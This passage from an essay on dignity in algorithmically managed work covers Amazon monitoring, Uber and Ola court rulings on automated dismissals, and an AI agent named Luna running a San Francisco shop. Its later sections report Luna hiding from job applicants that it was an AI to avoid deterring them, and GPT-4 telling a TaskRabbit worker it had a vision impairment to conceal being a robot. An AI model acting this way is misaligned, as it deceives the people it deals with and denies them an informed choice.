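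Proof that monitoring exhausts people wouldn't show that it violates their dignity. Night shifts exhaust nurses too, but a hospital doesn't wrong its nurses just by running night shifts.

### What a worker is really able to do

The capability account of dignity gives strain and exhaustion a more direct role. It comes from the Indian economist Amartya Sen and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who judge how well people's lives are going by what they are really able to do and be, which Sen calls their capabilities. He points out that a rich man who fasts may eat as little as a poor man who starves, but the rich man could eat if he chose.

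In the same way, two pickers may both work all afternoon without going to the toilet, one because there was no need and the other because she was afraid of a blue bar on her supervisor's screen. Their scanner records are identical. On the capability account, the second picker lacks something important that the first has, even if no rule forbids her to leave her station.

Sen also stresses that the same resources give different people different capabilities. Ten minutes is generous for a worker whose station is next to the toilet, but not for one with a bad knee at the far end of the building. An employer may think it fair to apply one threshold to everybody.

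In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), Nussbaum argues that a life worthy of human dignity requires at least a minimum of ten capabilities, among them bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment. The last includes "being able to work as a human being", which means using practical reason and having relationships of mutual recognition with other workers. Sen prefers to leave the choice of capabilities to public discussion rather than fix a list. Nussbaum can therefore say that a job with no room for judgement falls short of this minimum whatever the staff think of it, while Sen would want to hear their views first.

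Laura Lamers, Jeroen Meijerink and colleagues applied the capability approach to software that manages workers in *A Capability Approach to worker dignity under Algorithmic Management* (2022). They thought other research had concentrated on how such software violates dignity, and they wanted a framework for also identifying when it promotes dignity. A scanner that displays instructions in Polish may let a newcomer to France do a job she otherwise couldn't get. Scheduling software that lets parents swap shifts without asking a supervisor gives them a real freedom.

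This correction is sensible, but it also shows a weakness in the account. Suppose a company secretly records its packers' movements and uses the data to design a bench that spares their backs. The packers can now do more than before, but the company has still used them without asking. Kleingeld would object, whereas someone who looks only at capabilities would have trouble explaining what the company did wrong. It is also unclear how much of Nussbaum's minimum an employer has to supply. She addresses her list mainly to governments, and a picker might exercise practical reason in the evenings, for example as the treasurer of a football club.

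### Excellence at storing shampoo

Bowie thought employers owe workers jobs in which they can develop their reason. The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre offers another way to ask whether work is meaningful. In *After Virtue* (1981) he describes "practices", complex cooperative activities with their own standards of excellence. Farming and architecture are practices, but planting turnips and laying bricks are not. Each practice has goods that people can get only by taking part in it, such as the satisfaction of designing a building that suits its site. Money and status are external goods because people can also get them in other ways.

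MacIntyre illustrates the difference with a child who plays chess for sweets. As long as the child wants only the sweets, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. Once he cares about chess, cheating would defeat his purpose. A picker whose employer rewards only her rate is in the same position as the child who wants only sweets, so it isn't surprising that workers look for tricks.

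By this standard, scanning and storing bottles of shampoo is probably too simple to be a practice, with or without software. Running a warehouse well might be one, because somebody has to know which goods leak, how to arrange shelves so that a short colleague can reach them, and what to do when a lorry arrives four hours late. Experienced workers learn much of this, and they can take pride in it and teach it to others. Software needn't prevent that, and it could even help if it showed a team the effects of the team's ideas. But a company that values only the scans gives people little reason to learn anything else, and if the software gives only preset answers, workers can't argue with it about what good work is.

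Workers may also find meaning in a job that their employer has done nothing to make meaningful. Some are glad to do dull work because it pays for a daughter's degree or because they like their coworkers on the late shift. These are good reasons to be satisfied, but they are little evidence that the job itself is good.

### A supervisor with a clipboard

Critics of Amazon's warehouses often object to the pace, constant observation, workers' lack of discretion, and managers who know people only as numbers, without separating these complaints. One way to see what the software has to do with each is to imagine a supervisor with a clipboard in its place.

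Taylor set a brutal pace at Bethlehem Steel without any software. Too high a pace mainly harms the body, and lower targets, longer breaks or more staff would fix that. But a company treats workers as mere means if it knows that its targets injure them and keeps the targets because replacing injured workers is cheaper than slowing down. The Senate committee alleged something close to this, so the dispute over Project Soteria is partly about whether Amazon did something worse than set its targets too high.

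Constant observation differs from ordinary supervision because no supervisor can watch thousands of people all day. Amazon itself made this point when it defended the latency measure. The CNIL thought that the completeness and permanence of the records set them apart from older kinds of monitoring. Observation that is harmless in small amounts can be objectionable when there is more of it. Few people mind if a neighbour notices them leaving the house, but most would mind if he wrote down every departure for a month.

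Still, observing workers doesn't by itself mean treating them as tools. Airlines record what pilots say in the cockpit, and pilots accept this partly because investigators listen to the recordings mainly after accidents. A warehouse could likewise restrict who opens a worker's record and for what purpose, which would resolve much of the complaint.

There is also a problem of consent when workers don't know what an employer is doing with their data. The CNIL found that until April 2020 Amazon hadn't properly informed its temporary workers before the scanners collected data about them. Amazon also used the month of records to reassign workers, plan teams and assess performance, among other purposes. On Kleingeld's view, a packer who accepts that the company must be able to trace a lost parcel hasn't thereby agreed to a weekly grade. Anyone who thinks that using a person's data is a way of using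 the person can object that Amazon treated workers as mere means, and storing the data for less time wouldn't answer that objection. Amazon would have to explain each use and let workers refuse the ones the job doesn't need.

Workers had lost discretion before the scanner, for instance when Taylor's planning department wrote instruction cards that a supervisor could read aloud from a clipboard. A scanner goes further by giving out the job one item at a time, so the picker never sees enough of it to plan a route or save the heavy boxes for later. As with Taylor's cards, this can fail to treat her as an end even if she agreed to it and nobody is merely using her. Better pay would compensate her for this but not correct it. To correct it, Amazon would have to change the job, for instance by letting pickers choose the order of their items or overrule an instruction that is plainly wrong.

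The serious complaint about being known as a number is that managers use the number to decide how to treat a worker, whatever she might say about it. Dürig's phrase "replaceable quantity" describes this treatment well. Hospitals also give patients numbers, but they do it to avoid mixing them up, and few patients feel degraded by it.

A supervisor with a clipboard can also disregard the reason for a picker's idle time, but he has to ignore more. He can see that she is limping, or that she spent those twelve minutes with a lost colleague. If he just writes down "12 minutes idle", he has decided that the reason doesn't matter. A supervisor who has only the blue bar may never learn that there was a reason. Amazon's procedure did include a conversation about retraining, which could have revealed it. The value of that conversation to the picker depends on whether the person she talks to can remove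 the idle time from her record or can only offer her training to pick faster.

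## Drivers dismissed by software and the demand for a human decision

An Amazon picker who fell behind at least talked to a supervisor. Between 2018 and 2020, Uber closed the accounts of four drivers in Britain and Portugal. It sent each driver a message accusing them of fraudulent activity and telling them that the decision was final. Only one of the messages explained what the driver had supposedly done, according to *Uber judgment*, an account of the subsequent case by the law firm BDK Advokati.

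"Dismissed" is a loose word here, because Uber regards its drivers as self-employed. Eurofound's *Dutch court rejects blanket employee status for drivers* (2026) records that in January the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to class them all as employees. But whatever their legal status, drivers who live on what the app pays lose that income when their accounts close.

### Two reviewers in Krakow

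Uber searched for fraud with software that applied dozens of rules. When the software flagged a driver, two members of a risk team in Krakow had to agree before Uber closed the account, and they had instructions to consider facts beyond the software's output. In March 2021 a lower court in Amsterdam accepted that people had made these decisions. A month later the same court ordered Uber to reinstate a different group of drivers, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reported. Uber had not appeared in court to defend that case, so the order is weak evidence about how the reviews worked.

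In April 2023 the Court of Appeal found for three of the four drivers. It wasn't persuaded that the reviews were "much more than a purely symbolic act". TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reports that Uber hadn't shown what the reviewers knew or what qualified them for the work. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for drivers the risk team had spoken to before deciding. The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, which the court thought made real human involvement plausible.

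The ruling concerned how Uber reached its decision and did not establish that the three drivers were honest. A driver who had cheated had the same right to a proper decision as one who hadn't. Uber was disappointed and maintained that its staff had carried out meaningful reviews. It also pointed out that the rulings covered only a few drivers in very specific circumstances.

### What Article 22 forbids

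The drivers relied on Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

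The article doesn't stop Uber from scoring drivers or closing their accounts. It applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company can try to escape it by putting a person at the end of the process. The legal scholar Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that European regulators count a person's involvement only if that person has the authority and competence to change the decision. The Dutch data protection authority proposed in 2025 that reviewers must also use this authority when a case calls for it.

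It is hard to check from outside whether a reviewer actually considers each case. If he confirms 2,000 flags in a row, he may be approving them unread, or the software may be very good. An inspector would want to know how long he spends on each case, whether he has any information that the software lacked, and how often disagreeing with the software affects his own evaluation. It is easier to establish whether he ever speaks to the driver, and the Court of Appeal gave that a lot of weight.

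In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made the rule harder to avoid. In a case about the German credit agency Schufa, it held that a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to make a contract. By the same reasoning, a fraud score that a risk team nearly always follows might count as the decision to dismiss a driver, though the case wasn't about drivers.

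### What Uber and Ola had to explain

People subject to such decisions are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The drivers asked Uber for this, and three drivers brought a similar case against Ola, an Indian rival whose system automatically deducted money from drivers for rides it classed as invalid. A lower court had already ordered Ola in 2021 to reveal the main criteria and the part each played, so that drivers could check whether a deduction was correct, as EU Law Analysis (2021) reported.

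The Court of Appeal went further in 2023, ordering Uber to explain how it used drivers' data to set pay and allocate trips, and Ola to explain its "fraud probability score" and the earnings profiles it used in offering work. The companies had to disclose the factors and their weights at an aggregate level, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision, but did not have to publish their code. A driver might learn that long detours counted heavily and that cancelled trips counted very little.

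Both companies objected that this would expose trade secrets and help cheats. A driver who knows that five detours a week trigger a flag can indeed stop at four, but the companies could tell drivers that detours count without revealing the threshold. Fountain Court Chambers (2023), one of whose barristers had advised the drivers' lawyer, notes that the judges found the companies' secrecy disproportionate to its effects on the workers.

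Metikoš welcomes most of this but criticises the court for granting the right to an explanation only where a decision is fully automated. If a competent person reviews the score and makes the final decision, the driver can't use this right to find out how Uber calculated the score, even if the score determined the outcome. The Austrian regulator had taken the opposite view in 2020. Oddly, the Dutch interpretation means that a company that improves its human review may owe its drivers less information about its software.

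After the drivers won, a judge found in October 2023 that Uber still hadn't explained the automated part of its decisions about two of them. It had mostly supplied more detail about the human review, which the Court of Appeal had called symbolic. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, an announcement by the drivers' union ADCU, says the penalty was growing by €4,000 a day. The judge thought Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid giving insight into its business model.

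### The fine of August 2026

The largest case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French regulator on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. In August 2026 it fined the company €824,990,000 for decisions taken between 2018 and 2022. The fine was about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

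In Krakow the question was whether the reviewers did enough, but in Uber's case the authority found no reviewers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber's system temporarily suspended drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, and when it suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. The suspected frauds included taking needless detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without meaning to complete them.

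Uber is appealing the fine. It says that suspensions were usually brief, that it never automated a permanent removal, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). If that figure is right, permanent removals were rare. But it covers only one year out of several and leaves out everyone the system suspended for a few days, who couldn't earn through Uber while suspended.

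The law may also weaken. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 so that a company could leave a decision to software alone even where a person could have made it. PPC Land remarks that the Uber case would have looked different under the proposed text.

### Pay that changes with every trip

Uber used to pay drivers by time and distance. According to Worker Info Exchange's *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, the company began replacing this system in 2020 with a price it sets before each trip, in Britain, the Netherlands and elsewhere, and made its commission in Britain variable in 2022. Worker Info Exchange is the campaign group behind the Amsterdam cases, so this is one side's account.

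The Court of Appeal held in 2023 that such pricing affects drivers considerably when "taken as a whole". A single fare that is £1 lower than expected makes little difference, but a driver who loses £1 on each of 15 trips a day loses £75 in a five-day week.

The best evidence on earnings comes from *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), in which Reuben Binns of the University of Oxford and colleagues analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in Britain. They worked with Worker Info Exchange and with drivers who had requested their own data from Uber. After Uber introduced dynamic pricing, average pay fell from about £22 to £19 an hour, adjusted for inflation but before drivers' costs. Uber's typical share of the fare rose from 25 to 29 per cent. Pay also became less predictable, and the gap between the best- and worst-paid drivers grew.

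The drivers volunteered, and those who felt cheated may have been more likely to take part. Comparing pay before and after the change also can't separate the effect of the pricing software from other possible causes, such as more drivers competing for trips. Still, the researchers had trip records rather than drivers' recollections, and a fall of about 14 per cent is large.

The study doesn't establish that Uber sets a particular driver's pay according to what it has learned about that driver. The American legal scholar Veena Dubal argued in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023) that ride-hailing companies do this. She relied partly on years of research among drivers, some of whom compared the work to gambling. But two drivers may get different offers for similar trips because one of them is three streets closer or because demand changed in the past minute. Only the company has the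 data that would show why the offers differed.

In September 2026 Worker Info Exchange brought a collective claim against Uber in Amsterdam relating to about 241,000 drivers (Irish Examiner, *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*). The claim alleges that Uber unlawfully profiles drivers to set their pay and allocate work, and that it trained its models on their data. The group's director, James Farrar, called Uber's use of its technology "an affront to their dignity as workers and as human beings" (TaxiPoint). Uber categorically rejects the allegations (MLex, *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm*, 2026).

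The moral complaint depends on which description is true. If fares vary only with time, place and demand, the drivers object mainly to low and unpredictable pay, and a guaranteed hourly minimum that counted waiting time would meet most of their objections. If Uber uses a driver's past choices to work out how little she will accept, she is in the same position as the courier with the 4.10-euro offer, and a minimum would not stop Uber from secretly using her choices.

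French drivers had made the broader charge years earlier. A leaflet from November 2017 read "UberUsé, regagne ta dignité!", a play on the French for "used". A year before, Emmanuel Macron had said that young people from poor suburbs who drove for Uber came home with dignity, even if they sometimes worked 60 or 70 hours for the minimum wage. An essay in The Conversation suggests that Macron meant the social standing that comes with a job and a suit, while the drivers meant the equal worth of persons. The essay counts the drivers' treatment as mere use because they carry the risks, have no reasonable alternative, and work for a company that could afford to pay them more. This charge of exploitation would apply equally to a minicab office that underpaid its drivers and dispatched them by telephone.

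### Whether only someone who can answer may judge

The drivers' complaint about losing their accounts is more plausibly an objection specific to automation. They wanted a person to hear them before Uber punished them. The American philosopher Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) offers a reason such a hearing might matter in itself.

Darwall describes a case in which someone is standing on your foot. You could tell him that it hurts and that it would be good if the pain stopped, which is a reason for anyone to help. Or you could tell him to get off, which claims the authority to demand it of him and treats him as someone who can recognise the demand and act on it. Darwall argues that people who make such demands are accountable to one another, so if the man answers that he is holding a door shut against a dog, you have to take that into account. For Darwall, a person's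 dignity includes this standing to make demands and call others to account.

Darwall wasn't writing about software, but one can build an argument from his idea:

1. When a company closes a driver's account for fraud, it accuses the driver of breaking a duty and imposes a penalty.
2. Holding someone to a duty means treating them as a person who can understand the demand and answer it.
3. So whoever imposes the penalty must be able to hear the answer, change the decision if the answer is good, and justify the decision in return.
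4. Fraud-detection software can't do this.
5. So if software alone closes the account, the driver suffers a penalty without anyone having held him responsible as a person.
6. Treating someone accused of wrongdoing in this way fails to treat them as an end.
7. So a company may not leave such decisions to software alone, even if the software is more accurate than its staff.

Premise 6 relies on the duty to treat people as ends, because the ban on using people merely as means rarely applies to a company that only wants to dismiss someone.

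Suppose software flags 1,000 drivers and is right about 950 of them. A hearing would help the other 50, but anyone who cares only about mistakes would drop the hearings once the software stopped making them. On Darwall's view, the 950 should have a hearing too. An accurate accusation can still leave out something relevant. A driver may have taken a longer route because a frightened passenger asked him to avoid a certain street. Another may have cheated once, the week his rent was due, and might ask for a second chance. But a driver who rigged the app for months and has nothing to say for himself loses very little without a hearing.

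The argument also covers fewer decisions than people often suppose. Sending an airport trip to a nearer car doesn't accuse any driver of anything, so premise 1 gives no reason to keep software from allocating work or planning shifts. Dismissal for low ratings is a less clear case. Uber might say that it isn't blaming a driver with 4.2 stars, only dropping someone customers don't like, much as a shop stops stocking an unpopular brand of biscuits. Premise 1 would then not apply, but Uber would be describing the driver as stock.

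Premise 4 was true of a system with dozens of fraud rules. It is less obviously true of current AI agents, because a driver could tell one about the frightened passenger and it could then reopen the account. Defenders of the premise would have to rely more on the last part of premise 3 and argue that an AI agent can't justify itself in the relevant sense because nobody can blame it or demand an apology from it. That claim is much easier to dispute than the claim that the program can't listen.

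### The dancer who auditions for an algorithm

Fritts and Cabrera argue in *AI Recruitment Algorithms and the Dehumanization Problem* that there is something wrong with using algorithms in hiring, even though nobody is being accused of anything. They begin with a 2019 survey of 484 human resources professionals, whose most frequently cited ethical worry about AI in recruitment was that it would "dehumanize" the process. They take this to mean removing people from the process. That is often harmless, as with a robot vacuum cleaner, so they need to show why it matters in hiring.

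Their example is a ballet dancer who has trained since childhood for an audition with the New York City Ballet. While she waits, she learns that the judges are going home and that software will assess her using millions of data points, her family's medical history and film of her dancing. She is heartbroken. She knows how to move an audience but has no idea how to dance for a program. Even if she gets the job, she will feel that the company wanted her measurements more than her dancing.

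They explain this with the idea of artificial values, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses to criticise Twitter. People talk to one another for many reasons that are hard to rank, but Twitter gives them a clear score in likes and retweets. Somebody likewise fixes a hiring program's values and their weights in advance, and nothing about the actual applicant can change them. A human judge might find that one dancer's earnestness counts for more than another's, without being able to explain why.

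This describes the dancer's disappointment well, but it is less convincing as an explanation of how she was wronged. Orchestras often hold auditions behind a screen, so that the judges can hear the player but can't respond to her as a person, and many musicians prefer this because it prevents prejudice. Fritts and Cabrera concede the difficulty. If the judges had all recently had a bad experience with someone who looked like the dancer, their capacity to be moved would count against her.

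Their argument is also hard to reconcile with the one drawn from Darwall. They value human judgement partly because it is too complex to spell out, but a driver accused of fraud needs a decision-maker who can tell him exactly what he did and why it matters. A reviewer in Krakow who closed accounts on a feeling he couldn't explain would have human values but would be no use to the driver. So the case for a human decision is probably stronger in dismissal than in hiring, and it rests more on hearing and giving reasons than on human sensibility.

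### Three replies to the demand for a hearing

Defenders of automation can argue that the company is still responsible for the decision. Uber's managers chose the rules and the penalties, and the regulator fined Uber over them. Drivers can't explain themselves to a speed camera either, and few people find that insulting, because drivers can contest the fine.

This reply succeeds against a total ban on automated decisions, because the hearing can come after the software has acted, provided it comes soon and can undo the harm. If an app suspends a driver at noon because his account seems to be in use in two cities, and someone with authority calls him by three and pays him for the lost hours if the alarm was false, he has had a hearing. The Dutch authority's finding on temporary suspensions may therefore be stricter than the argument requires, if the suspensions were brief and drivers could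 contest them. But a company that explains its decision only to a regulator, several years later, has not given the driver a hearing.

The argument also applies to human managers, so it isn't answered by another reply, that they are often arbitrary too. A foreman who sacks someone because he dislikes their face, without hearing them first, is arguably worse than the software because he could have listened. The Krakow reviewers were people too, and on the court's findings they gave three drivers no more chance to speak than a program would have. So the complaint is about punishing someone unheard, which employers could do long before they had computers. Automation makes it easy to do to thousands of people and removes the supervisor who might have hesitated.

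The most interesting reply is that a consistent system can show workers more respect than a person does. Given a choice between a dispatcher who gives the best trips to his friends and a program that applies published rules to everyone, tells each driver which rule he broke and sends disputed cases to a panel that can overrule it, most drivers would sensibly choose the program. But the panel is a large part of the reason to choose it, and premise 3 requires nothing more than such a panel. If the company abolished the panel because it overturned only 2 per cent of decisions, the rules would be just as consistent, but the drivers in that 2 per cent would have no one to appeal to.

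The demand that survives is fairly modest. Before a penalty for alleged misconduct becomes final, someone who can change it must hear the worker. This would not affect most algorithmic management, but it would have required Uber to do for the other three drivers roughly what it did for the fourth.

### How people react to being judged by software

Psychologists have tested whether people mind an identical decision more when it comes from an algorithm. In *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair* (2020), David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon ran four laboratory experiments with 798 people in total, and a randomised experiment with 1,654 people in an organisation. Participants considered personnel decisions, such as promotions, made by either an algorithm or a person. They thought the algorithm's procedure was less fair because they assumed it reduced people to numbers and left out qualities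 and circumstances that are hard to quantify.

Surveillance by software seems to bother people too. Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek reported four experiments in *Algorithmic Versus Human Surveillance Leads to Lower Perceptions of Autonomy and Increased Resistance* (2024), with 107, 157, 117 and 814 participants. In one, people thought up ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or a supposed AI system monitored them over a video call and told them to produce more. Those with the AI monitor came up with fewer ideas, and about 30 per cent of them criticised the monitoring afterwards, compared with about 7 per cent of those with a human monitor. In the largest experiment, participants imagined working in a call centre. They felt they lost less autonomy and were less inclined to resist if the software was meant to help them improve rather than to grade them.

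Management by algorithm may also harm workers socially. Arthur Jago and colleagues found in *Algorithmic Management Diminishes Status* (2024) that people expect a worker to have lower status if the boss is an algorithm. A human manager's time is scarce, so getting some of it suggests that the worker matters.

In the experiments reported in *Humans Judge, Algorithms Nudge* (2021), Roshni Raveendhran and Nathanael Fast found that people accepted tracking of their behaviour more readily if only technology was involved, because they worried less about someone judging them. They therefore felt more autonomous, whereas Schlund and Zitek's participants felt less autonomous. The purpose of the monitoring may explain the difference. Someone who wants to know how often she interrupts colleagues might prefer to learn it from a machine, while someone whose job is at stake might want a person who can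 hear her side.

For *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (2022), Bing Bai and colleagues ran a 15-day experiment in a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba. Half of the pickers got their lists of goods from a machine and half from a human distributor. Those who got them from the machine rated the process as fairer by about one standard deviation, a large effect, and worked 16 to 18 per cent faster. Presumably the pickers suspected the human distributor of favouritism.

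But he had no favourites, because the researchers used the same rule to assign the lists in both groups. The difference in perceived fairness therefore reflected what the pickers believed about the process, not how it divided the work. People who feel they have been treated as objects can be mistaken in the same way. If an algorithm turns a worker down for promotion, she may assume that it ignored her years of training new staff, when it actually gave them more weight than her manager would have.

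A company also cannot defend itself by showing that its workers feel respected. A driver may be grateful for a warm letter from the "review team", signed with a first name, and never discover that nobody read his case. He has been treated the same way as a driver who was furious at getting a cold automatic message. The experiments are good evidence about stress, resentment and people's willingness to work for a company, all of which matter. But to find out whether Uber wronged a driver, one has to ask who looked at his case, what they knew, and whether anything he said could have changed the result.

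## A San Francisco shop where an AI manager hired and dismissed staff

In April 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests how AI agents behave when they run real businesses, opened a shop managed by an AI agent called Luna. The shop, Andon Market, sells books, candles and prints. Luna interviews applicants, draws up rotas and writes the staff handbook. Uber's fraud software did none of these things, though it did check drivers against its rules and send some of them a message.

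Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave its AI manager, Luna, $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna then designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. It runs the shop through email, a phone line and security cameras. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes customers picking up a telephone to tell Luna what they are buying, while the human staff greet them and restock the shelves.

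Reports differ on which AI model Luna runs on. The Next Web names Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the Japanese site TechFeed says Claude Opus 4.8. A photograph with KQED's December podcast episode *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows a tablet in the shop listing the model as Claude Fable 5.2. The lab has probably changed the model at least once.

It is also unclear how independent Luna is. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post from the shop's second week, Luna claims to make dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input. But according to The Next Web, every major decision in the shop's first months followed a human prompt.

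Andon Labs is the legal employer of everyone in the shop. When it launched the experiment, it promised them "guaranteed pay, fair wages, and full legal protections". It added that, "for now", nobody's livelihood depended on an AI's judgement alone (quoted in Fortune, 2026). A reader on Hacker News objected that if Luna could dismiss people, their livelihood did depend on its judgement, unless humans checked its decisions. The question arose in practice in August, when a worker was dismissed.

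### Seventeen late arrivals in 23 shifts

The employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once, when working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. According to TechFeed's summary of a report by the technology site The Decoder, the employee had also bought snacks on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

Six days before hiring the employee, Luna had written a handbook that called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and dismissal after more. An agent like Luna can work with only a limited amount of text at a time and must look up anything older in its stored notes. The handbook dropped out of its working memory, and Luna didn't look it up. It formally recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other eleven pass.

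Eventually someone at Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the handbook and the grounds for dismissal. Luna found the rules but suggested only a warning. The researcher pointed out that the employee had already had several formal talks, including a written warning. Luna went through the whole record and recommended dismissal, with a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the employee.

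Accounts conflict on how much warning the employee had received. The Next Web and Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* describe months of escalating warnings and extra training. But according to TechFeed, Andon Labs had earlier reported that Luna and Mona, the AI manager of its Stockholm café, gave no warning for any of the 27 unexcused late arrivals across the two workplaces. The accounts may cover different periods.

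The other staff don't seem to have lived in fear of Luna. One part-time employee told Pirate Wires (*The First Human Fired by AI*, 2026) that this was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called his manager "a damn near non-entity". He found his former colleague unreliable and worried more about whether the shop could make money. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports that the shop had lost $62,000 in four months, and that Luna answered "no worries" when people were late and granted days off even when that meant closing the shop. It adds that both employees and Andon Labs call the AI bosses "kind, but sometimes dumb".

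### Who decided

Andon Labs wrote of the AI manager "Luna's decision to fire the employee" in a 14 August blog post, quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), and called it the first such case it knew of. Barmann's *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (2026) also attributes the decision to Luna, though he thinks the shop is mainly a marketing tool. The Next Web concludes from the conversation logs that Luna did not decide on its own, and Andon Labs conceded that Luna "needed a nudge from us".

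The Next Web's description is more accurate. Someone at the lab raised the question and told Luna what its first answer had missed, and people made the final decision. If Luna had been a human consultant, most people would say the company sacked the employee on the consultant's advice.

Luna's advice wasn't inevitable, however. Andon Labs replayed the case with seven AI models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time, and the more capable models did so more consistently, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did. In a later test, the much older GPT-4o recommended dismissal in 20 per cent of runs. Three runs are too few to show much about any one model, but the results do suggest that the lab's prompts allowed a different answer, and that an employee's prospects may depend on which model the company uses.

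Andon Labs found all the models too generous when hiring. Luna's preferred replacement for the dismissed employee had several warning signs in their application, but the models favoured hiring them in all 21 replays. Luna couldn't reach any of the applicant's referees, but still gave the applicant a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring them. The lab stopped the hire by insisting on at least one reference.

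### What the applicants didn't know

Luna advertised the original jobs on Indeed and interviewed people by phone. It offered some of them work after one call of five to 15 minutes, and it didn't always tell interviewees it was an AI unless they asked. Luna said that being AI-run was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing" because it would confuse candidates and "likely deter good applicants".

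That explanation is the best evidence against the practice. Employers needn't tell applicants everything, but Luna didn't disclose that it was an AI because it expected some of them to care. An applicant who would have hung up on an AI had no chance to, so the call fails the tests of whether she could have refused. Even Nozick, who defends most voluntary exchanges, makes an exception for cases like this.

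Luna apparently told the truth when people asked, which makes this milder than Kant's false promise, but few people think to ask an interviewer whether she is human. An earlier model, GPT-4, did worse in a test that OpenAI described in its 2023 report on the model. It asked a worker on the odd-job website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment.

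How badly Luna wronged an applicant by not saying it was an AI depends on what the applicant did before finding out. Someone who lost ten minutes of her evening has a small complaint, but someone who had already resigned from another job has a serious one. A sentence in the advertisement would have prevented both. It might have deterred some good applicants, but those are the people who were denied the chance to decide whether to work for an AI.

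The applicants may not have known that they were contributing to research, either. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* describes the shop as an experiment to see how an AI system can manage people. By Kleingeld's standard, someone who agrees to an interview for a sales job hasn't agreed to help a laboratory study its interviewer. Staff who learned about the experiment and chose to stay probably have agreed to this, but a rejected applicant who never learned that her interviewer was an AI has not.

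### Cameras in the shop

Luna uses the shop's cameras to run the shop, and OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, records that Luna surveilled employees. Shop assistants expect cameras and might accept them as protection against theft, but that doesn't mean they agree to be supervised through them. Amazon's scan records raised the same objection, that workers who agree to one use of their data haven't agreed to every use. Andon Labs could answer it by telling the staff what Luna looks for in the footage and letting them object before it acts on what it finds.

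Suppose an AI manager sees an employee on the phone and then bans phones from the shop floor. A human shopkeeper might have asked about the call first and learned that it was from a child's school. A ban for everyone doesn't single out that employee, but it also leaves no one with a reason to ask what the call was about.

Luna's monitoring was very patchy compared with Amazon's system. Patchy monitoring feels more relaxed, but staff can't easily tell which lapses will count against them later.

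### Whether the dismissal was fair

The better question is whether Andon Labs treated the employee as an end, since dismissing someone usually isn't a way of using them. Treating the employee as an end includes letting them respond before someone with authority decides. Andon Labs at least had people who could have listened and overruled Luna. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, thought a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner.

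He is probably right, but a stricter boss might have been fairer. An employee whose manager answers "no worries" when they are late can reasonably conclude that lateness is all right. If this went on for weeks before the lab brought up the handbook and added up all 17 late arrivals, the employee would have lost the job for conduct the manager had seemed to accept. If there were months of escalating warnings, this complaint largely disappears. The dispute over the warnings therefore matters more to the fairness of the dismissal than whether Luna or the lab made the decision.

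Luna's own alternative, a final warning and two weeks to improve, would have answered the complaint in either case. It would have given the employee clear notice that the handbook now applied.

### Luna as the user

If anyone used the staff, it may have been Luna itself. Luna has no body, so to sell candles it asks the staff to put them on shelves. That looks like using the staff, if Luna has ends and intentions at all.

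The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that a system has beliefs and goals if attributing them to it is a good way to predict what it will do. Luna easily meets this standard, because assuming that it is trying to stock a shop helps predict its orders. But even a chess program meets it. For Kant, a person must also be able to examine an end and give it up because pursuing it would be wrong. Andon Labs gave Luna its main end, profit. That alone doesn't show that Luna fails Kant's standard, because most shop managers also get their targets from head office.

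If Luna can't act on moral principles, it is more sensible to conclude that Kleingeld's test doesn't apply to it, since a prohibition is meant for those who can understand and follow it. Otherwise, Luna would fail the test with everyone, including a customer who happily bought a candle. Similarly, a cat that wakes its owner for breakfast gets what it wants from her without asking, but nobody thinks it has violated the Formula of Humanity.

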